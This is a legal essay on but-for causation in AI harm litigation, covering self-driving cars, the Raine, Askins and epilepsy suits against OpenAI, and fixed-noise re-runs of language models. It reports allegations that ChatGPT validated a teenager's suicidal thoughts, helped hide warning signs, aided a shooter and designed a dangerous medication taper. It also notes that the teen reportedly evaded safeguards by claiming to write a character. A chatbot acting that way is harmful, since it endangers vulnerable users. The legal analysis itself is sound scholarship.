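| Survive, but would have died untreated | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average gain over no treatment | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |

The two treatments have the same survival rate and average effect, but only the second kills people who would otherwise have lived. Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A treatment with a positive average gain can therefore still do substantial harm, as long as the expected benefit is larger.

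This bears on an argument that makers of self-driving cars might use. Suppose that over a large number of journeys human drivers would kill ten people, while a self-driving system kills four. A family sues over one of the four deaths and says that a human driver would have avoided it. The manufacturer replies that its system can't have caused the death, because it is safer than a human. These figures are invented, but they are compatible with at least two very different situations:

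| Deaths | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| With either driver | 4 | 1 |
| Only with a human driver | 6 | 9 |
| Only with the system | 0 | 3 |
| Total with human drivers | 10 | 10 |
| Total with the system | 4 | 4 |

In the first situation, a human would have killed the same four people, so the family is wrong. In the second, a human would have avoided three of the four deaths. The averages are identical in both, so the manufacturer can't use them to show which situation applies. The averages alone are consistent with any chance from 0 to 100% that a human would have avoided this death.

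The family needs evidence about the crash itself. If a child ran out from between parked cars two metres ahead, probably no driver could have stopped. If the software mistook a white lorry for the sky, nearly any driver would have stopped. If the family can prove that a human would have avoided the crash, then using the system rather than a human driver caused this death, even though it saved six lives overall.

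Beckers and colleagues describe a subtler version of the argument. A hospital uses software that is better than people at finding brain tumours, but the software misses one that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The hospital may agree that a human would probably have saved this patient, but it argues that using the software is the best policy and that the court should consider only outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

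Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default, which is accurate but too lenient on the hospital. If the court compares the hospital's policy with one of using human readers, a human reads this patient's scan and the patient probably lives. But if the court considers only the actual policy, and the software always gives the same answer for the same scan, no other outcome was possible, so the software could never count as harming anyone, however many tumours it missed.

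Average accuracy matters to whether there was a breach. A hospital that replaces its human readers with more accurate software has probably acted reasonably. If so, the law didn't require a human reader, and the family can't use one as the replacement just because a human would have done better on this scan. They would have to find another fault, such as the lack of a second check on types of scan that the software often gets wrong. The right comparison would then be the software with that check, and the average accuracy of human readers would no longer matter.

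In its motion, Tesla made a similar point about averages, saying that a safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting countless others. This is a serious argument that Autopilot wasn't defective, but it doesn't help Tesla on causation, because if Autopilot did embolden McGee, he might have kept his eyes on the road without it.

When a human driver is the right comparison, the court still has to decide what kind of driver to assume. Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a manufacturer will prefer that comparison to a careful driver. In a claim over a car with nobody at the wheel, a careful driver seems the better choice, because the law would have held a human driver to that standard. But Autopilot needs a driver, and the court in *Benavides* couldn't replace McGee with a careful one, because he would still have been driving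 if Tesla had switched Autopilot off on that road.

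## Whether to hold fixed what users, professionals and others did

In *Benavides*, the jury could imagine a different Autopilot, but it still had to predict what George McGee would have done in a car that had it. Claims about chatbots depend even more on such predictions, because a chatbot usually hurts someone only through what a person does after reading its answer. Tort law treats the relevant facts about people in different ways:

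- **The user's state before the breach.** Courts hold it fixed, as they do with a thin skull.
- **The user's reaction to a different output.** Courts predict it from whatever evidence they have of the person's habits.
- **Other people's independent failures.** Courts usually hold these fixed, but not if the breach helped to bring them about.
- **Other sources the user would have turned to.** Courts predict these too, and the law is unsettled if the other source would also have been in the wrong.

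It is much harder to separate these facts when someone has talked to the same system for months.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a Californian high school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI that August. According to their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), he started using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024. The suit alleges, Fortune (2025) reports, that over thousands of interactions the chatbot became his "closest confidant", validated his most self-destructive thoughts and sought to displace his family.

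Adam's parents blame OpenAI's design choices. They allege that the company gave ChatGPT a humanlike warmth that made users attached to it, instructed it to assume the best about users' intentions, and did nothing when a monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages.

OpenAI replied in a November 2025 filing, quoted by Insurance Journal, that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Each side's main points imply a different view of what to hold fixed.

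| What the party points to | What it implies about the counterfactual |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: risk factors from before he used ChatGPT | Hold his history fixed, and he would have died whatever ChatGPT said |
| OpenAI: more than 100 directions to seek help | He would not have acted on a better response either |
| OpenAI: breach of the terms of use | Compare with a user who obeyed the terms, or assume he would have got round any safeguard |
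| OpenAI: other people ignored his cries for help | Hold their failure fixed, so that sending him to them again would have achieved nothing |
| The family: design choices | Change the design from the start, and let his state of mind and his relationships change with it |

No court has decided between these. In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August.

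By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. There was still no reported ruling on causation. If ChatGPT is a service, the families may lose their design-defect claims, for which the natural but-for test is what would have happened with a redesigned ChatGPT, but they would still have their negligence claims.

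Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation, and notes that California's test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test still requires a counterfactual in most cases, because under California's standard jury instruction, conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

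### A history of risk

OpenAI says that Adam told ChatGPT he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts, among other risk factors, for several years before he first used it. A court would hold that history fixed. The history alone isn't a defence, because a harm can have more than one but-for cause. OpenAI would also need to argue that Adam would probably have died when he did even if ChatGPT had responded properly.

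Evidence that someone was at high risk doesn't establish that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a proper response leads to 2 deaths a year among every 10,000 teenagers with a certain history, and a bad response leads to 3. If bad responses never save anyone, two of the three deaths would have happened anyway, so the chance that the response made the difference in any one of them is a third. In general, with $r_0$ as the risk after a proper response and $r_1$ as the risk after a bad one, the chance is:

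$$\frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

Now take teenagers at ten times the underlying risk, so that $r_0$ is 20 in 10,000. If they are also more easily influenced by a bad response, $r_1$ might be 60, and the chance rises to two thirds. A history of risk therefore helps OpenAI if it made Adam likely to die whatever ChatGPT said, and helps his family if it made him more susceptible to what ChatGPT said. (A court with the transcripts would have better evidence about Adam than a group average.)

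A court should hold his state of mind fixed as it was when the alleged breach began, and the family's claim covers months of conversation. If those conversations made him worse, his state in April 2025 was partly a result of the alleged breach, and the court should not hold it fixed. OpenAI avoids this difficulty by pointing to the years before he used ChatGPT.

On the normality view, Adam's history could be a cause or a background condition, depending on whom he is compared with. Such a history is unusual among teenagers but presumably common among people who talk to a chatbot about suicide. The second group seems the better comparison because the safeguards exist for them. On the contrastive view, both sides could be right. Having this history rather than none may have caused Adam to die rather than live, and ChatGPT's giving the responses it did rather than safe ones may also have caused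 this. Only the second claim is about the effect of OpenAI's conduct.

### More than 100 directions to seek help

OpenAI's count of the times ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or trusted people is a basis for predicting from habit, like the evidence that the steel erector never wore a belt. If more than 100 such directions didn't save him, one more probably wouldn't have.

This would be a strong answer to a complaint that ChatGPT gave too few directions. But the family complains about the rest of the design, so the replacement might be a system that ended the conversation or brought in a person. Some such safeguards would work without Adam's cooperation, as automatic brakes would have worked without McGee's. In contrastive terms, giving 100 directions rather than 101 probably made no difference, but continuing the conversation rather than ending it might have.

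The directions also came among thousands of messages, some of which allegedly encouraged him. His reaction to that mixture is weak evidence of how he would have reacted to a consistent system. Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from a different suit against OpenAI, includes a statement by the company that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI gave the example of a chatbot that points to a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. So the number of directions matters less than when they came and what ChatGPT wrote around them.

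The transcripts should show this. OpenAI filed them under seal and complained that the family had quoted them selectively. In a December update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

OpenAI's arguments are also in some tension with each other. It says that Adam repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. If so, he may have been following ChatGPT's advice, which makes it harder to argue that he ignored advice to seek help.

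### Breaking the terms of use

OpenAI says Adam Raine broke its terms by using ChatGPT without the required parental permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. In the court filing, which Futurism quotes, OpenAI attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to his misuse.

If Adam had obeyed the terms, these conversations would probably not have taken place. That makes his misuse a but-for cause at most. It doesn't show that OpenAI's design made no difference, just as McGee's admission that he wasn't paying attention didn't clear Tesla. (A jury could still reduce the damages for a user's own fault.)

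For a but-for defence, OpenAI has to predict that he would have got round a better safeguard too. OpenAI says he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was creating a character. That is good evidence that he would have got round any safeguard that accepted the same excuse, but much weaker evidence that he would have got round one designed to notice that the excuse didn't fit the rest of the conversation.

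A normality ordering based on the terms of use would make Adam's conduct the better cause, but OpenAI wrote the terms. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies that Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In effect, Edelson takes the norm from how the product behaves instead of from its terms. That seems more realistic for a product that teenagers can open without asking anyone.

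### Cries for help

According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help. If they had, tort law would normally hold their failure fixed, but that could hurt OpenAI's case. If nobody else was going to respond, a safe response from ChatGPT might have been the only thing left that could save him. A flag played the same role in the either-check hospital once the radiologist had been careless. The failure helps OpenAI only if the replacement response would have relied on the same people, for instance by only sending Adam back to them.

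Their failure may not have been independent of the alleged breach, either. According to Gizmodo, Matthew Raine testified to the US Senate that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving out something his family could have seen. If it did, the alleged breach helped to hide a sign, and a court can't treat the family's failure to see it as a fixed fact.

On the normality view, it also matters who should have responded. Like the hospital's assigned doctor, someone who had a particular responsibility and understood the danger would be a better candidate for a cause than an acquaintance who didn't understand it. OpenAI's evidence on this is Adam's own account, and a person in despair may not describe the people around them accurately.

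### "Another chatbot would have said the same"

OpenAI also says that Adam told ChatGPT he had obtained detailed information from other sources, including another AI platform and a website. This suggests a defence that will probably come up in many AI cases, which is that the user would have got the same answer from a rival chatbot or a search engine if the chatbot had refused.

In a simpler example, a shopkeeper asks a chatbot how much weight a wall bracket will hold. The right answer is 50 kg, but the chatbot carelessly says 100 kg, and an overloaded shelf falls on a customer. If the developer's duty was to make sure that any answer was right, the court replaces the wrong answer with 50 kg. The shopkeeper would then have had no reason to look elsewhere, so a defence based on what the shopkeeper would have found elsewhere fails. That defence matters only if the court imagines the chatbot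 declining to answer.

| The other source | Its effect on the claim against the chatbot's developer |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's leaflet, which has the right figure | No defence, if the shopkeeper would have read it |
| A leaflet with a misprint that was nobody's fault | A real but-for defence |
| A rival chatbot that would carelessly have said 100 kg, but which the shopkeeper never asked | A defence on the plain but-for test, unless the court refuses to consider another party's hypothetical wrong |
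| A rival chatbot that the shopkeeper did ask, and which also carelessly said 100 kg | Overdetermination, if either answer was enough, so section 27 of the *Restatement* makes both causes |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Section 27 covers acts that occurred, so it doesn't apply to a rival chatbot that nobody consulted. That rival is more like the assassin's backup, who would have poisoned the drink but never had to. The NESS test still counts the first chatbot's answer as a cause, and so does the Halpern–Pearl definition, which lets us hold fixed that the rival gave no answer. Teng's broad exception would stop the developer from relying on what the rival would have done, but the narrower rule that Steel and Williams regard as settled would not.

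There is good reason to prefer the broad exception here, as there was in *Baker*. Without it, the more chatbots made the same mistake, the harder it would be to win a claim over it. The normality view has a similar weakness, because an answer that every chatbot gives seems normal and therefore less of a cause.

Even the misprinted leaflet supports the defence only if several things would have happened. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the shopkeeper would have found the leaflet, a 90% chance that they would then have believed it, and a 90% chance that they would then have loaded the shelf in the same way. The chance of the same accident is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. That leaves only a 35% chance that the customer would have avoided it, so the claim fails. Another necessary step with a 60% chance would reduce the 65% to 39%, and the claim would succeed.

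A long personal conversation adds many such steps. To replace what Adam allegedly got from ChatGPT, another system would have had to engage with him for months, win the same trust and respond to his worst thoughts in a similar way. That he is said to have found the information elsewhere doesn't show that any of this would have happened. If he found it before the conversations his parents blame, having the information was not enough by itself.

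Askins's complaint describes one reason such conversations are hard to replace. Since about 2024, ChatGPT has had a memory feature, on by default, that lets it draw on a user's past conversations. A rival chatbot given the same question would not have that history. In another of the coordinated suits, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT introduced his 15-year-old son, Mathias, to existential ideas unprompted. He told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. If the chatbot raised a subject the user had not asked about, he may have had no question to type into a search engine instead.

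OpenAI's best reply would be to start the substitution earlier. If ChatGPT had declined to be Adam's confidant in the autumn of 2024, he might have found another chatbot and built up a similar history with it. But OpenAI would have to say which chatbot, and there is some evidence that they were not interchangeable. 404 Media describes a study in which researchers asked versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about suicide in October 2024, putting each of 30 questions to each chatbot 100 times. The three differed in whether they answered directly. However, the study used standalone questions and a smaller ChatGPT model than the one Adam is said to have used, so it can't show how a rival would have behaved after months of conversation.

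### When another person commits a crime

Phoenix Ikner shot Madison Askins, a bystander, at Florida State University on April 17, 2025, in an attack that killed two people. Askins alleges that ChatGPT discussed mass shootings with him, answered his questions about weapons and told him when the student union was busy. According to her complaint, he "would have been unable" to carry out the attack without this help. To satisfy the but-for test, she only has to prove that he probably wouldn't have shot her without it.

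A court can't hold the shooting itself fixed, because then nothing that happened before it could count as a cause. It has to start with Ikner's intentions as they were when the breach began and predict what would have followed. The prediction depends heavily on which breach Askins can prove:

- If ChatGPT should have refused to answer, OpenAI can make the substitution argument, which is strong for facts that anyone could look up.
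- If ChatGPT should have been less agreeable, the court has to ask whether Ikner would have lost the will to attack.
- If OpenAI should have reported him, his intentions can stay as they were, because the police might have stopped him.

OpenAI has said that it sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may refer an imminent threat to the police. A claim based on a failure to report therefore requires predicting what the reviewers and the police would have done. Askins alleges that the crucial conversations took place in the days and hours before the attack, which may have left the reviewers and the police little time to act.

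Her evidence about agreeableness includes OpenAI's withdrawal of an "overly flattering or agreeable" update to GPT-4o, which supports her claim that the company could adjust this trait. But OpenAI released and withdrew that update in late April 2025, after the shooting, so this is weak evidence of how agreeable the version Ikner used was.

Even if Ikner would have attacked anyway, without the answer about busy times he might have come at a quieter hour, when Askins was somewhere else. The answer would then be a but-for cause of her injury, though perhaps not of the attack. Timing also matters in the case of the driver whose earlier speeding happened to bring the car to the crossing at the wrong moment. But speeding on an earlier road doesn't generally make a collision at the crossing more likely, while helping a gunman find a crowd makes him more likely to hit someone.

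In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. These arguments are mainly about duty and foreseeability, so the court could accept them without deciding what Ikner would have done. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, his deliberate choice would also prevent any earlier carelessness from being a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's graded theory would treat him as a much better cause than OpenAI, but would not exclude OpenAI as a cause.

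### When the user follows the advice

In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If she followed the schedule because she trusted it, Wright and Puppe would say it contributed to her decision, regardless of what she would have done without it.

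The but-for test depends on whether she had already decided to stop taking the medication. If she would have kept taking it until a doctor told her to stop, a refusal from ChatGPT would probably have saved her. If she had already decided to stop, a court holds that decision fixed as part of the prior state, and the schedule affected only how she stopped. Without a schedule she might have stopped all at once, which can be more dangerous. The family could then make a stronger case by comparing the schedule with a firm warning and a referral to her neurologist, and arguing that these would have changed her mind.

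Her parents also allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. That may help to establish a breach, but it doesn't identify what caused her death. A licence would not by itself have made the schedule safer, just as one would not have kept the ship's officer awake in *The Empire Jamaica*. A licensed neurologist might have refused to reduce the dose, or might have reduced it while monitoring her. The family would need to show that such care would have prevented her death.

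Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a related claim. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay medical care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. The but-for test here replaces that advice with advice to see a doctor promptly. His willingness to follow the bad advice is some evidence that he would have followed good advice, though people may find it easier to follow a chatbot's advice to stay at home than its advice to see a doctor.

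### A doctor who would have ignored the warning

Professionals are supposed to check what an AI system tells them, so when a system fails to give a warning, its developer can argue that the professional would have overruled a correct warning. In the scan case, a court would have to predict whether the radiologist would have dismissed a flag. The dispute about relying on someone else's hypothetical wrong matters only if dismissing the flag would have been careless, and whether it would have been depends partly on the tool.

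Suppose the tool reads 1,000 scans, ten of which show tumours. It flags nine of the ten, along with 10% of the 990 healthy scans, which is 99 false alarms. Only nine of its 108 flags, or about 8%, mark actual tumours. A radiologist who gives most flags a brief look may be acting reasonably. If a reasonable radiologist could have missed this tumour in a brief look, the developer isn't relying on anyone's wrongful conduct, and even Teng's broad exception doesn't help the patient's family.

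But the radiologist may have learned to dismiss the tool's flags because so many were false. If proper testing would also have cut the false alarms to 2% of healthy scans, there would have been about 20, and nearly a third of the flags would have been real. The radiologist might then have taken the flags more seriously. In that case the habit of dismissing them is partly a result of the developer's breach, so the court shouldn't hold it fixed.

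The developer's records of past overrides can also mislead. A radiologist who acts on 11 of the 108 flags has overruled about 90% of them, but has never ignored a correct warning if those 11 include all nine tumours. The useful figure is how often this radiologist dismissed flags on scans like the patient's, and there may be very few such scans.

The radiologist's own testimony also needs care. A radiologist who is a defendant has a reason to say "I would have acted on a flag", because this shifts some of the blame to the developer and avoids admitting to another kind of carelessness. The developer will want to show that the radiologist would have ignored a flag, but it may also want to argue that the radiologist trusted the tool too much. These arguments are in tension, because someone who accepted a wrong report without question might well have accepted a correct one. Both can be true if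 the radiologist mainly wanted to save time, since a report with no flag lets them sign off the scan and a flag creates work.

Even a firm prediction that the radiologist would have dismissed the flag might not settle the claim. If the hospital sent every dismissed flag to a second radiologist, the patient would also have missed that second reading because there was no flag, and the court would have to predict what the second radiologist would have done.

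## Re-running an AI system: randomness, missing records and proof

Someone with the right records can sometimes re-run an AI system with one thing changed, which lets a court observe part of the counterfactual instead of predicting it. The court must still predict how people would have acted, such as what a radiologist would have done if the system had flagged a scan.

In a hypothetical case, a homeowner asks a chatbot how to thaw a frozen pipe. The chatbot recommends a blowtorch, the homeowner uses one, and the house burns down. The developer had carelessly left out a safeguard against dangerous household advice. Both sides agree what the safeguard should have been and that the homeowner would have followed any answer. The only open question is what the chatbot would have answered with the safeguard in place.

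### What a re-run needs

To repeat the original conversation exactly, an expert needs:

- the same version of the model
- everything the model received, including earlier messages, stored memories, search results and the developer's hidden instructions
- the settings that control how the model picks its words
- the random numbers it used, or the seed (the number that started the random number generator)

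The random numbers matter because they help determine which words a language model writes. As *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) explains, a neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Separate software, called the sampler, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Developers could make the model always take the most likely token, but there is evidence that this makes its writing worse.

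Running an AI system again with the same seed may not reproduce the same answer. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, note that a server handling several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. They get exact repeats only by running requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server with a fixed model. If a company hosts the model for the public, an expert can usually only ask the question many times and report how often each answer comes up.

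The homeowner probably has little more than a copy of the conversation. The developer has the rest, unless it has deleted the logs or retired the model. Developers often resist handing over this material, arguing that it is unnecessary or a trade secret, and a claimant may need some evidence of a fault before a court will order disclosure.

Suppose the developer still has the model. An expert asks the pipe question 1,000 times without the safeguard and 1,000 times with it, and the chatbot recommends a blowtorch 300 times and 200 times. So the harmful answer had a probability of 0.3, and would have had a probability of 0.2 with proper safeguards. (The number of runs matters. With 100 of each, a gap as big as 30 against 20 would turn up about one time in ten even if the safeguard did nothing.)

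### Drawing again, or keeping the same luck

The homeowner's lawyer can easily argue that the safeguard would probably have prevented the fire, because the chatbot gives a safe answer 80% of the time with the safeguard in place.

But this argument also works for a useless safeguard. If the chatbot recommended a blowtorch 30% of the time with or without the safeguard, the lawyer could still say that a safe answer was 70% likely with it. The homeowner got an unlucky answer, and running the chatbot again would probably produce a safe one. The lawyer would be crediting the safeguard with an improvement that comes only from re-running the chatbot.

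*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between interventions and counterfactuals. Running the changed model again shows the effect of an intervention, meaning what tends to happen on new occasions. A but-for question is about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened on the original occasion with the same random draws.

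Tort law's usual rule supports the same conclusion, since it holds fixed whatever the breach did not influence. Suppose a customer tells a betting agent to put £100 on red, the agent carelessly puts it on black, and the ball lands on red. Nearly everyone would say that the customer would have won if the agent had followed the instruction. This treats the result of the spin as fixed, because the choice of colour had no effect on the ball.

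To treat a chatbot's random numbers like the ball, we need to say what "the same luck" means when the probabilities have changed. The Gumbel-max method is one way of doing this. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, developed it for questions such as whether a patient who died would have lived under a different treatment policy. For each option $t$, with probability $p_t$, the computer draws a random number $g_t$ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. It then picks the option with the highest total:

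$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_t\,(\log p_t + g_t)$$

This method picks each option with exactly the probability given by $p_t$. It also separates the model's probabilities, $p_t$, from the randomness, $g_t$, so we can change one while holding the other fixed.

Suppose for simplicity that the chatbot's whole answer comes down to one word, "blowtorch" or "hairdryer". Here are two possible draws:

| Noise for blowtorch, hairdryer | Totals without the safeguard (0.3, 0.7) | Answer | Totals with the safeguard (0.2, 0.8) | Answer |
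|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.4 | 0.30, 0.04 | Blowtorch | −0.11, 0.18 | Hairdryer |
| 2.5, 0.4 | 1.30, 0.04 | Blowtorch | 0.89, 0.18 | Blowtorch |

The safeguard would have saved the house in the first case but not in the second, where the randomness favoured the blowtorch too strongly.

With two options, only the gap between the two noise values matters. Without the safeguard, "blowtorch" wins if its noise is ahead by more than $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, which happens in 30% of draws. With the safeguard, it needs a lead of more than $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, which happens in 20%. The safeguard changes the answer only when the lead falls between those figures, in 10% of draws. We know that this draw was one of the 30% that produced a blowtorch, so the chance that the safeguard would have changed it is:

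$$1 - \frac{0.2}{0.3} \approx 0.33$$

In the same experiment, the homeowner therefore has an 80% chance of having avoided the fire if we draw the noise again, and a 33% chance if we hold it fixed. The claim meets the civil standard of proof only if we redraw it.

### What the 33% assumes

The lower figure depends on an assumption that Oberst and Sontag call monotonicity, which here means that the safeguard never turns a safe answer into a harmful one. The Gumbel-max method always satisfies this assumption when there are only two options, but the experiment doesn't show that the assumption is true.

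The totals (300 harmful runs without the safeguard and 200 with it) don't show how many runs would have been harmful either way. The same is true of the death tolls for human drivers and self-driving cars.

| What the safeguard does | Of the 300 harmful runs, how many it would have avoided | Chance that it would have saved this house |
|---|---|---|
| Never makes a safe run harmful | 100 | 33% |
| Makes 80 safe runs harmful | 180 | 60% |
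| Leaves the new answer unrelated to the old one (a fresh draw) | 240 | 80% |
| Makes 200 safe runs harmful | 300 | 100% |

Every row fits the experiment. Oddly, the homeowner's case gets stronger the more often the safeguard would have backfired for somebody else. The probability that it would have prevented the homeowner's harm passes 50% once it makes more than 50 safe runs harmful. Backfiring is plausible, since a safeguard that warned the chatbot about electricity near water might steer it away from the hairdryer and towards the blowtorch.

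Oberst and Sontag show that no amount of data can settle which of these mechanisms is right, because nobody can observe the same run both ways. This is plainly true of patients, but a chatbot may be different. Its sampler is a program that used actual random numbers, and a developer that had kept those numbers could feed them in again.

Re-running the system with the same random number would give a definite answer, but that answer may depend on a programming detail no user would care about. Suppose one programmer's chatbot draws a number between 0 and 1 and recommends a blowtorch if the number is below 0.3, or below 0.2 with the safeguard. Another programmer's chatbot also recommends a blowtorch below 0.3 without the safeguard, but above 0.8 with it. Both chatbots recommend a blowtorch 30% of the time without the safeguard and 20% with it. If the random number is held fixed, the safeguard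 prevents a third of the harmful answers in the first chatbot and all of them in the second. It would be strange for one homeowner to win and the other to lose because of that difference.

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the choice of mechanism needs a justification. They say some mechanisms are unnatural but several natural ones remain, and they defend the Gumbel version mainly because it is simple and has precedent in research on how people make choices. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing a research tool, but a losing party in court could fairly ask why it should be bound by that choice.

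### Whole answers

Real answers contain hundreds of tokens, and the method needs a separate set of noise for each token. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, a model generates an answer stating that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and generate the rest with fresh noise, the answer continues with thanks to the user for asking. If we reuse the original noise, it continues with the statement that purple "is the color of lavender", which keeps the structure of the first answer.

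The original seed isn't enough to restart the model halfway through an answer, because the expert would use the first random numbers on tokens that originally got later ones. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes a few integers, and rebuild the noise from that. These records take so little storage that a developer would struggle to call keeping them a burden, although whether reasonable care requires it is a separate question.

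A test of the method used two small open models to answer 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. After one token in each answer was changed, the models regenerated the rest. The new text was closer to the original when the models reused the original random noise than when they used new noise.

If nobody stored the noise, it is sometimes possible to infer noise that could have produced the text, as Ravfogel and colleagues do, and then run the altered model with it. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this gives a range of possible answers. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which applies the idea to student writing, offers a simpler way to recover the noise and uses it to control how closely new text resembles the old.

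Changing one detail can alter the rest of an AI system's output even when the noise is held fixed. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve, kept the noise and regenerated the story. It began the same way, but Captain Maeve got her lost love back. If a chatbot is this sensitive, it might have told a homeowner with another name to use a hairdryer, and the name would then pass the but-for test.

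Like the name, the safeguard the court is testing could change the answer by luck. Adding any sentence to the chatbot's instructions, even one about tax returns, might have done the same. In an exact replay, the missing sentence would then count as a but-for cause of the fire. Courts use proximate cause to exclude similar coincidences, such as speeding that brought a driver to the crossing at the wrong moment. An exact replay is therefore more convincing when the repeated runs also show that the safeguard makes the harmful answer rarer.

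Ravfogel and colleagues found a related problem when they altered models instead of prompts. Changes aimed at one feature, such as how a model treats gender, also altered unrelated text. An expert who adds a safeguard to the old model may therefore change much more than the breach.

Keeping the noise fixed can preserve an answer's words without preserving its meaning. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. Suppose we ask what the agent would have done if it had met a lion. Keeping the noise makes "2" more likely again, but option 2 is now to face the animal. They instead sort actions by meaning, for instance into cautious and courageous, and carry the caution over to the new situation. In tests on a game, short biographies and online comments, this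 kept meanings more consistent than keeping the token-level noise did.

Their approach suits a court, which cares whether the advice was dangerous, not how the chatbot phrased it. It also needs only samples of the model's output, so a claimant's expert could use it without access to the model's internals. But someone has to choose the categories, and "dangerous" and "safe" may be too coarse if the safer chatbot would have recommended a heat gun, which can also start a fire.

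When the missing safeguard is a filter that checks finished answers, the expert can run a much simpler experiment by giving it the actual blowtorch answer and seeing whether the filter blocks it. The filter acts after the random draw, so the expert doesn't have to choose between fresh and fixed noise for the harmful answer, but may have to for whatever replaces it.

### The doubling of risk

Under the fixed-noise formula, the chance that the breach made the difference is above 50% only if the harmful answer was more than twice as likely without the safeguard as with it. The same formula applied to teenagers with a history of risk in *Raine*.

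Courts have long used this arithmetic in toxic tort cases, which concern illnesses from drugs, chemicals and similar substances. The relative risk is the rate of illness among people exposed to a substance, divided by the rate among people who were not. If it is above 2, most cases among exposed people are in excess of the number expected without exposure, and a patient can succeed with these figures alone.

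Oberst and Sontag note that early epidemiologists implicitly assumed monotonicity when they drew causal conclusions from relative risk. In a toxic tort, monotonicity means that the chemical never protects anyone from the illness. That is often a fair assumption about a poison, but it is less safe for a sentence added to a chatbot's instructions, as the electricity warning shows.

Without the assumption, the doubled risk is enough to prove the claim but isn't always necessary. If $p$ is the probability of the harmful answer without the safeguard, and $p'$ is the lower probability with it, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the harm lies somewhere between these limits:

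$$1 - \frac{p'}{p} \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1, \frac{1 - p'}{p}\right)$$

| Harmful answer without the safeguard | With it | Lowest chance of avoiding the harm | Highest chance | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% | 100% | The claimant |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 22% | 33% | The developer |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 33% | 100% | It depends who has to prove the point |

In the last row, neither the homeowner nor the developer can prove whether the chance is above or below 50%. Whoever carries the burden of proof therefore loses, unless the court makes an assumption that no experiment can test.

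### The UK statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, has made the most detailed official attempt to deal with unprovable counterfactuals in AI cases. It describes its statement as covering non-deliberate AI harms under English private law, and published the final version on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement isn't binding, but Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026).

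The taskforce thinks ordinary causation rules are adequate. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that the difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. APIL, which represents injured people's lawyers, welcomed the draft but asked for more detail in several areas, beginning with causation. The final version covers causation in considerably more detail.

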